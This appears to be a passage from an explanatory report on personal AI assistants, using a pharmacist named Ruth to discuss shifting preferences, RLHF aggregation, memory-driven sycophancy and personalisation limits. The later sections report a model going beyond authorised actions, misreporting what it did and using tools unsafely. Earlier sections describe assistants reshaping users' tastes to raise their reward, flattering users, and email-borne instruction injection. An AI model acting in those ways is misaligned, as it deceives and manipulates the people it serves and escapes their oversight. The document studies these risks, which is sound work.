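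*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios on everyday topics. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it, and they struggled to recognise when a change in one part of a person's life made other memories invalid. Deleting those memories would also be a mistake, because a memory that no longer supports a decision can still be true as history (*PACMI*, 2026). The assistant should stop using the father's fall as a reason to decline, but it still needs the remark to understand why Ruth declined before.

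### Which Ruth to serve

Even with perfectly dated records, the assistant would still have to decide whether to follow Ruth's earlier wishes or her later ones when they conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but ordering the burger would make her original instruction worthless.

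The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices by imagining each future and picking the one they would like best. Her best-known example is having a child. Before people have a child, they can't know what it will be like for them, and the experience may change what they care about. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

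Being chief pharmacist could change Ruth in this way. She now likes working with patients and finds budgets dreary. After two years in charge, she might enjoy budgets and hardly miss the patients, and that prospect might sadden her now. On Paul's view, the assistant can't settle the matter by forecasting her satisfaction, but it could help her consider whether she wants to find out how the job would change her.

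A model that has read hundreds of accounts by pharmacists who became managers can estimate how Ruth would feel afterwards, even if she can't imagine it. This is a good reply to the claim that she can't know how satisfied she would be. But Ruth might judge the same life differently before and after the change, and predicting both judgements doesn't determine which should count.

Another view, which avoids picking a date, holds that what is good for Ruth is what a fully informed version of her would advise her actual self to do. The philosopher Peter Railton defended an influential version of this idea. The informed Ruth is advising someone with a frail father and a history of losing her nerve, so she might recommend the shared post even if, with all her knowledge, she would not need a trial year herself. This view is close to the endorsement standard.

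The philosopher David Sobel objects that there may be no such adviser. To compare the lives open to her, Ruth would need to know what it is like to live each one, including 20 years as a manager and 20 years without any ambition to be one. Living one of those lives might leave her unable to appreciate the other. Her advice could then depend on the order in which she experienced them, and there would be several informed Ruths with different opinions. The objection matters less for everyday uses of the idea, because any informed version of Ruth would presumably want her to know the salary and the state of the department before she replied.

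### When a system can change its own yardstick

So far Ruth has changed for reasons of her own, but an assistant that chooses her food, filters her messages and suggests what to do at weekends will also change her. If its developers judge it by how satisfied she is, it can improve its score by giving her what she already likes or by changing her tastes to match what it provides.

Carroll and colleagues describe this formally. In the usual account of an AI system's task, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores the result. They add a second quantity, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action can change both the world and θ:

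(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same event can therefore get different scores under different values of θ. The researchers call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best under every state of mind the person could reach.

In their simplest case, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the assistant maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, it will show him conspiracy theories whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

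The effect also occurs with milder tastes. Suppose Ruth's assistant orders her dinners. She likes cooking with fresh ingredients and rates a week of them at 7, a week of ready meals at 2 and a week of doing her own shopping at 6. After ten weeks of ready meals, she would get used to them and lose patience with cooking. She would then rate ready meals at 9, fresh ingredients at 3 and her own shopping still at 6.

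If the assistant serves her existing taste for a year, her weekly ratings total 52 × 7 = 364. If it orders ready meals from the start, they total 10 × 2 + 42 × 9 = 398. An assistant that maximises her ratings over a year will therefore change her taste. Over any period shorter than 35 weeks, it would get a higher total by serving the taste she already has.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean to be aligned with someone who can change. Here is how each would score the two plans for Ruth's dinners, if her taste would stay the same without the assistant:

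| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Fresh ingredients | Ready meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's in each week, about that week | 364 | 398 |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end of the year, about the whole year | 364 | 468 |
| Initial reward | Ruth's at the start, about the whole year | 364 | 104 |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth's as she would have been without the assistant | 364 | 104 |
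| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's in each week, if the plan has no effect on how her tastes develop | 364 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's this week, about this week only | 7 | 2 |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever Ruth the designer considers right | 364 or 156 | 104 or 468 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ruth's: none may be worse off than without the assistant | Forbidden | Forbidden |

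Real-time and final reward favour changing her taste, final reward more strongly because it doesn't count the ten weeks she disliked. Initial, natural shifts, constrained and myopic reward all favour leaving her taste alone, which seems right for ready meals.

Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Ruth now spends her evenings quietly at home, which she rates at 7. The assistant could persuade her to join a choir, which she would rate at 2 for ten weeks and at 9 from then on. Many people would say that a good friend should encourage her to go. But the four definitions that protected her from ready meals would also rule out persuading her to join the choir, because the scores are identical. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that with a different story, the same mathematics can describe an influence that seems desirable.

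The protective definitions have other faults. Initial reward can lock people into whatever they wanted when the system first learned about them. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one, and will turn him back if he recovers. Initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him for ever, even after he wanted to stop.

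Natural shifts reward avoids some of this lock-in by letting the person develop, but it can't credit the assistant for helping someone develop further than they would have alone. Constrained reward may leave the assistant with little it can safely do. Myopic reward doesn't reliably prevent influence, because some influence raises reward immediately. Sensational headlines, for example, get clicks today and destroy a reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose them. The fully informed adviser is an example of privileged reward. This approach works if the designer picks the right version of Ruth, but the definition was supposed to settle which version is right.

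The researchers propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows any influence that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant. Among the plans that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. No plan for the dinners meets the condition, so the assistant must order nothing. The Ruth who has come to love ready meals would rather do her own shopping than cook, the Ruth who loves cooking would rather cook than eat ready meals, and no mixture satisfies both.

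These toy examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows how the person's reward function changes, which no assistant does. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self counts. In practice, a system could follow ParetoUD where it permits something useful and ask the person about the rest. Ruth can say today whether she would like a push towards a choir, and her answer is evidence about which influences she accepts, though it reflects only her present self.

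How much of this applies to a personal model depends on its training. A model trained only to predict Ruth's next email is not rewarded for making her later emails easier to predict, so it has no direct incentive to change her. That incentive appears if developers train it on her satisfaction over months, or if they keep the versions that users are least likely to abandon.

A model can also influence a person without any incentive to do so. Kirk and colleagues warn of feedback loops like those in recommender systems, which can narrow a person's tastes over time. If Ruth's assistant books Italian restaurants because she went to two last month, she will go to more of them, and the records will seem to confirm that she loves Italian food. Weighting recent data heavily makes this worse. With a half-life of two months, nearly all the evidence about her taste in food would come from meals the assistant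 chose.

### Memory and flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A personal model has more opportunity for it than an ordinary chatbot, because it has information about its user's opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a history of real conversations makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave these histories, or short profiles based on them, to five models and asked for advice on personal conflicts. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged that the user had done anything wrong.

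Adding a profile increased over-agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became 25 per cent more agreeable when it had the full conversations. Artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user also made Llama 15 per cent more agreeable, so some of the effect comes from having any long conversation in the input. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model flatter the user.

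In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Conversation history made the explanations reflect those views more only when the model had correctly inferred them, and the increase was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model that predicts a person better can therefore also flatter them more.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a much larger effect from commercial memory systems, which save short notes about a user for later conversations. They had language models write conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question. A model then had to answer a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong answer. These are the percentages of questions on which GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer for the user's mistaken one:

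| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the moral questions rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0. The main cause seems to be that the notes tend to record what the user believed and omit the assistant's reasons for disagreeing. If the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. Memory helped when the user had been right, correcting the models' answers to between 72 and 87 per cent of the moral questions they had first got wrong. So the notes pulled the models towards the user's opinion whether or not it was true.

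The conversations were artificial, and the moral questions had answers that most people agree on, unlike many of Ruth's. The study also counts any move towards the user's belief as a fault, but whether it is one depends on the model's task. If Ruth wrongly believes that nervous people make bad managers, a digital twin should repeat the belief, because that is what she would say. An adviser that repeats it to her could talk her out of the job. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reflects this distinction by testing whether an agent can correctly decide when to use a memory and when to ignore, limit or update it.

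These experiments measure what models write, which may not persuade users. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who used language models to learn about politics searched more selectively for information. They also mention a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. One extreme case doesn't show what would happen to Ruth, but an assistant that observes her for years will have far more than 300 hours with her.

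### Whether the drift stays small

A defender of Gwern's plan can reply that this matters less for one person than for AI systems meant to preserve human values indefinitely. Ruth's assistant only needs to stay close to her values for perhaps 40 years. Her husband, her job and whatever she reads change her anyway. A little extra drift would do no great harm, and she can correct the assistant whenever it gets her wrong.

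This is a reasonable reply if the drift has no consistent direction. Suppose the assistant shifts one of Ruth's personality traits by 0.02 standard deviations a year, about as much as average trait levels change from one year of age to the next in Wright and colleagues' data. If the direction is random each year, the typical total after 40 years is 0.02 × √40, or about 0.13 standard deviations. If the direction is always the same, the total is 0.8, as large as the average fall in extraversion between adolescence and age 90. Flattery and convenience probably push in a consistent direction.

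Ruth's corrections might not catch a slow shift either, because she would judge the assistant by her current tastes. In the dinner example, she is happier with the assistant at the end of the year than at the start, and has nothing to correct.

Measuring the drift would require comparing users with people who don't have such an assistant. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to start using one now or in several years, and have someone other than the assistant question both groups about their values every year. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations after one year, with the usual statistical standards, they would need about 39,000 people in each group, so a short trial of ordinary size would miss drift this slow. After ten years of steady drift in one direction, the difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 400 people in each group would be enough.

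A trial like this measures an average effect, so it can't show how Ruth herself would have turned out without the assistant. Her developers could still keep a copy of the model from the first year and periodically show recent decisions to both the copy and Ruth. If she approved of more and more decisions that the old copy predicted she would have hated, the assistant might be changing her, or she might simply have grown older. It would help to distinguish the two if the assistant gave no advice in some randomly chosen parts of her life, as long as habits from the other parts didn't spread to them. Ruth could also write down now which changes in herself she would welcome. If the assistant has led her to spend her evenings at a choir in ten years' time, it will matter whether she had asked to be pushed in that direction.

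## How this compares with training on many people's feedback

A personal model needs years of records, and it may still misjudge Ruth or slowly change her. She could avoid most of this by using an ordinary assistant, which has learned from strangers' feedback what people tend to like. Wearing the recorder makes sense only if the personal model serves her noticeably better.

### How comparisons become scores

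From raters' comparisons, the reward model in RLHF learns a score u for every answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

If A and B have equal scores, people are expected to prefer each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they are expected to prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the noisy-rationality formula from the dessert example, applied to many people instead of one.

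In an example from Gârbacea, 60 per cent of raters want a direct answer (A) and 40 per cent want one with caveats (B). A's score then settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B's. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A six times in ten, so the score doesn't show whether people are divided or just unsure. (Gârbacea also argues that a pooled reward model can't tell unanimous raters from evenly split ones. That is too strong, because an even split gives a gap of zero and near-unanimity gives a large one.)

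The language model then trains to score highly, and this exaggerates the majority. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(u(y)/c),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and c is 0.1, the odds on A become 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1. A preference held by 60 per cent of raters ends up deciding 98 per cent of the answers.

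### Pooled feedback as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when raters differ. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives:

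BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where n is the number of answers and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The name comes from an old voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one score can improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This means that each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer that wins more often overall than another must have the higher score.

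Now add a third answer, C, which only lists questions for the user to think about. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. These are the percentages who prefer each answer to each of the others:

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B (with caveats) | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
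| C (questions only) | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of raters rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The pooled model gives only 40 per cent of people their first choice. B may still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

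Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who want A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40, C's rises to 50, and A wins. Ruth has no rival raters to outvote in her own model, although she might still act differently because she is being recorded.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that when the chatbot leaves the grant out, each of the 80 per cent of users who don't need it gains 1 point and each of the others loses 20. Users lose 3.2 points on average, but they prefer the omission in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns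 to leave the grant out.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. In practice, the options to compare are all the texts a model could write, and the model changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. The Borda result therefore suggests what pooling feedback tends to do, but real reward models may depart from it.

It also applies to a reward model trained on Ruth alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the day of the week and a rater's momentary errors as hidden context. If Ruth wants direct answers after a night shift and caveats on a quiet Sunday, a personal reward model without data on when she slept will combine these preferences by the same rule. Sleep data from her wristband would help here too.

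### When a personal model does better

If only the first two answers are available, a pooled model that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of users. A personal model does better on average only if its chance of correctly identifying each user's preference is above 60 per cent.

Combining weak personal evidence with knowledge of the majority doesn't lower this bar. Suppose the evidence about a user points to B, and such evidence is right equally often for both kinds of user. The probability that this user really wants B is

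0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6(1 − s)),

which is more than one half only if s is more than 0.6. With worse evidence, the model should ignore it and give A. If 95 per cent of people agreed, the evidence would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Personalisation therefore has most to offer where people are evenly divided, as they may be about tone or risk, and little where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as the correct dose of a drug.

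Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, which means users with minority tastes gain and nobody loses. This is true only if the model never mistakes a majority user for a minority one. If s is 70 per cent, the overall share of satisfied users rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The share rises from 0 to 70 per cent among users who want B, but falls from 100 to 70 per cent among those who want A. A personal model could protect the majority by giving the common answer unless it has strong evidence that the user wants something else, or by asking the user.

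A personal model's advantage grows when a request involves several preferences at once. If users split 60/40 on each of five independent preferences, such as length and formality, a model that follows the majority on all five suits only 8 per cent of users completely. A model that identifies each preference correctly 70 per cent of the time completely suits 17 per cent of users, and one that is correct 90 per cent of the time suits 59 per cent. In Park and colleagues' survey, predicting the most common answer was right 59 per cent of the time and the best forecast from Claude was right 73 per cent of the time, so a personal model can do better than the majority answer on questions like those.

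### What personalisation adds in practice

Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* describes a test closer to Ruth's problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, as achievement and care for her father do in the job offer. They picked 152 of the 959 Americans who had filled in the values questionnaire, choosing people whose profiles differed as much as possible. Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained on pooled preferences.

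A second model judged how strongly each response expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated this ranking with the person's own ranking. A third model rated each response's reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Personalisation | Rank correlation | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic facts | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.372 | 3.81 |
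| Relevant values, plus changes to internal activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Relevant values, plus adapters trained for them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts added almost nothing, and picking the relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. The strongest method quadrupled the correlation but made the reasoning somewhat worse. Human ratings fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88.

The benefit was also much smaller when 51 people judged how strongly responses expressed particular values. On a scale from 1 to 6, prompting with the relevant values raised the score for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. The researchers left out the adapters to avoid differences of style, so it is unknown whether readers would notice the strongest method more. Ruth might hardly see the difference with prompting alone.

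Values to do with power, status and achievement were the hardest to bring out. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because ordinary training makes models caring and cautious. If Ruth ranks achievement highly, some of the caution learned from strangers' feedback could remain in her personal model and make it less aligned with her.

The study measured the values a response expresses and did not aim to predict anyone's choices or satisfaction. A response can give achievement the right weight and still be bad advice. In a sample of 10,000 real requests to chatbots, only a quarter of those asking for personal advice contained one of these value conflicts.

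### Data, cost and who can check

Pooled training needs very little from each person. One comparison each from 1,000 people measures the size of a majority to within about three percentage points, and the result is used for every user. If a single comparison reveals what someone really prefers 70 per cent of the time, Ruth would have to make nine independent comparisons of the same kind before the majority of her answers was right 90 per cent of the time.

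Adding more raters doesn't reveal what one particular person wants. Gwern remarks that RLHF succeeded by not learning any actual human's preference. He cites researchers who found that people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35 per cent of the time, and who took this as a reason to let language models do the judging. Some of that disagreement probably comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. Telling the two apart requires asking the same people again, and a personal record naturally includes repeated judgments by the same person.

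Pooled feedback often comes from few people but covers many subjects. Kirk and colleagues report that earlier models usually had fewer than 100 raters, and Gârbacea mentions a few thousand for models that serve billions. According to Ziems and colleagues, managers and clients often choose which values raters should reward. Still, the raters will have judged answers about pensions and chest pain, which Ruth's log may not cover at all.

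The cost of a personal model depends on how often it learns. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, a system that runs thousands of adapters on one graphics processor, which makes occasional updates for each user fairly cheap. Gwern wants the model to train on everything it reads, which he estimates costs more than three times as much as ordinary use. He advises designers to plan for over $1,000 a month in 2026. Prices are falling quickly, but at that price Kirk and colleagues' worry that personalisation will widen the gap between rich and poor seems reasonable.

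Each kind of model can be manipulated in its own way. An ordinary assistant may follow instructions from anybody who can write in its input, so an instruction hidden in an email may work, and the same instruction may then work on every other user's assistant. Gwern speculates that a model trained to be one particular person would treat the instruction as that person would treat a phishing email. Ruth, for example, has no reason to send her passwords to a stranger. But an attacker who knows her could write something she would plausibly agree to, and a model that trains on the mail it receives might learn a false fact from the attacker's email. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that a profile of her values would be just as useful to somebody who wanted to persuade her.

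Faults are much easier to find in a shared model. Suppose a serious mistake occurs once in 10,000 decisions. If Ruth's assistant makes 100 decisions a day, she will encounter one about every 100 days and may not recognise it. A million people using one shared model at the same rate would encounter 10,000 a day, and outside researchers could reproduce them. Gwern thinks the only meaningful test of a personal model is a long one judged only by its user. Ruth is the right person to judge whether an email sounds like her, but she is poorly placed to tell whether the assistant has gradually changed her taste.

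### A shared base with a personal layer

Every realistic personal model starts with what a language model learned from other people, so the choice is really about how much of their influence to keep. One approach that Gârbacea describes splits the reward for user i into a shared part and a personal part:

r_i(x, y) = r_shared(x, y) + d_i(x, y),

where x is the request and y the answer. The shared part could cover accuracy and clear writing, while d_i covers how much detail Ruth likes.

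A standard statistical rule shows how quickly the personal part should take over. With n ratings from Ruth, the best estimate of her taste is

(n × her average + k × everyone's average) / (n + k),

where k is the variance of the noise in one rating divided by the variance between people. Suppose people on average want a level of detail of 4 out of 10, and four ratings from Ruth average 8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and people differ by 1, k is 4 and the estimate is 6. After 36 ratings with the same average, it is 7.6. If people differed by 4 instead of 1, the first four ratings would already give an estimate of nearly 7.8.

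A shared model can also learn where it needs a personal layer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and the model detected answers on which the two conflicted. Ruth's assistant could use the common answer if the range is narrow, and otherwise consult her records or ask her.

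Developers can build each person's layer from shared parts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the 19 values and combined the relevant ones for each user. Developers can test 19 adapters far more thoroughly than a million, although values may interact badly when a model combines them. Such a layer could reflect how much Ruth cares about achievement, but the model would have to learn of her promise never to work for a certain hospital group from her records.

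### Whose limits should apply

Gwern thinks only the user should steer a personal model. He calls this principle "mental sovereignty", and it rules out even a company's terms of service. He holds that the model must be able to be rude or heretical if its owner is, and that the owner's ethics are none of the developer's business. He accepts that imposed rules may have a place in widely deployed superintelligent systems, but not in a private model.

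Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. At the top, the law forbids some output, such as incitement to genocide, no matter who asks for it. Companies then add their own rules, so one might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values and another might refuse. Users control the rest, such as style and reading level.

For Ruth, the two positions would rarely conflict. If she would never invent management experience to get a job, a faithful model of her wouldn't either, whatever the company's rules. Limits matter more when a user wants to do harm. Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who adapts a model to post misogynistic comments at scale. Being faithful to that person would not stop the model from helping. Gwern expects other people to have personal models that screen what reaches them, but this would not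 protect anyone who can't afford one.

His objection is stronger against company rules than against the law. Kirk and colleagues themselves name profit among the motives behind such rules, and a rule that protects a company's reputation may not protect anyone else. But the law often lags behind what models can do, so dropping company rules would leave third parties with little protection until the law catches up.

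Gârbacea supports personal models but wants "bounded personalization". She would let users decide matters that mainly affect them, such as tone and format, and keep the same rules for everybody on factual accuracy, safety and harm to others. This works well for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an assistant that takes actions affects other people nearly every time. Even declining a job affects the hospital and Ruth's husband. A better test might be whether Ruth would be entitled to take the action herself. Under that test, her assistant could turn down any job for her but could not read a colleague's medical file, because she isn't allowed to read it either.

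The records also include third parties. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients who are affected by a language model they never use, because their doctor takes notes with it. Ruth's sister is in the same position, since the assistant also learned from things she said in confidence. Ruth's consent doesn't settle what the assistant may do with that information.

Protecting the user from herself is harder to justify. Gârbacea wants personal models to challenge people's beliefs and expose them to other views, which Gwern could regard as the steering he opposes. They could agree when the user asks to be challenged. Gârbacea notes that many people would rather not live in a bubble, and a model that raises objections because Ruth wants to hear them is still doing what she wants. They would still disagree about a gambler who doesn't want protection.

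### Knowing what someone wants and pursuing it

Neither pooled nor personal training guarantees that a model acts on what it has learned about people's preferences. Gwern remarks in passing that an AI that understands something doesn't necessarily care about it. In RLHF, the language model can score highly by exploiting errors in the reward model. A personal model might correctly predict that Ruth would hate an email and send it anyway, because another part of its training rewarded finishing tasks.

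*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

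Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A persistent assistant may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past. If Ruth asked such a model to "sort out" the offer and the hospital's form required her signature, it might sign for her and tell her only that it had replied.

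These accounts draw on a report in the *Wall Street Journal* and give no figures for how often the model overstepped. They also do not show whether it predicted that users would object. It may have been wrong about what they had authorised, which would be a failure of knowledge. The shopping agents that Shimizu and colleagues tested are a clearer example of the gap, because they marked evidence as missing and bought the item anyway.

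Ruth's developers could look for the difference by having a copy of the model, with no power to act, predict her reaction before each important action. If the copy predicts approval but she is angry, the assistant doesn't know her well enough, and more questions or records may help. If the copy predicts anger and the assistant acts anyway, another five years of recording won't solve the problem. The test would stop working if developers rewarded the model for predictions that made its actions look acceptable, since it could learn to predict approval every time.

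A simpler precaution is to have the mail software hold any message that accepts or declines a contract until Ruth confirms it. This works whether the assistant misunderstands her or ignores what it knows, but nobody can accept the job while she is at sea. OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra before release because one model would have served everybody. Ruth's adapter, however, might strengthen or weaken the same tendency to overstep, and the only way to find out which is to test her own version.
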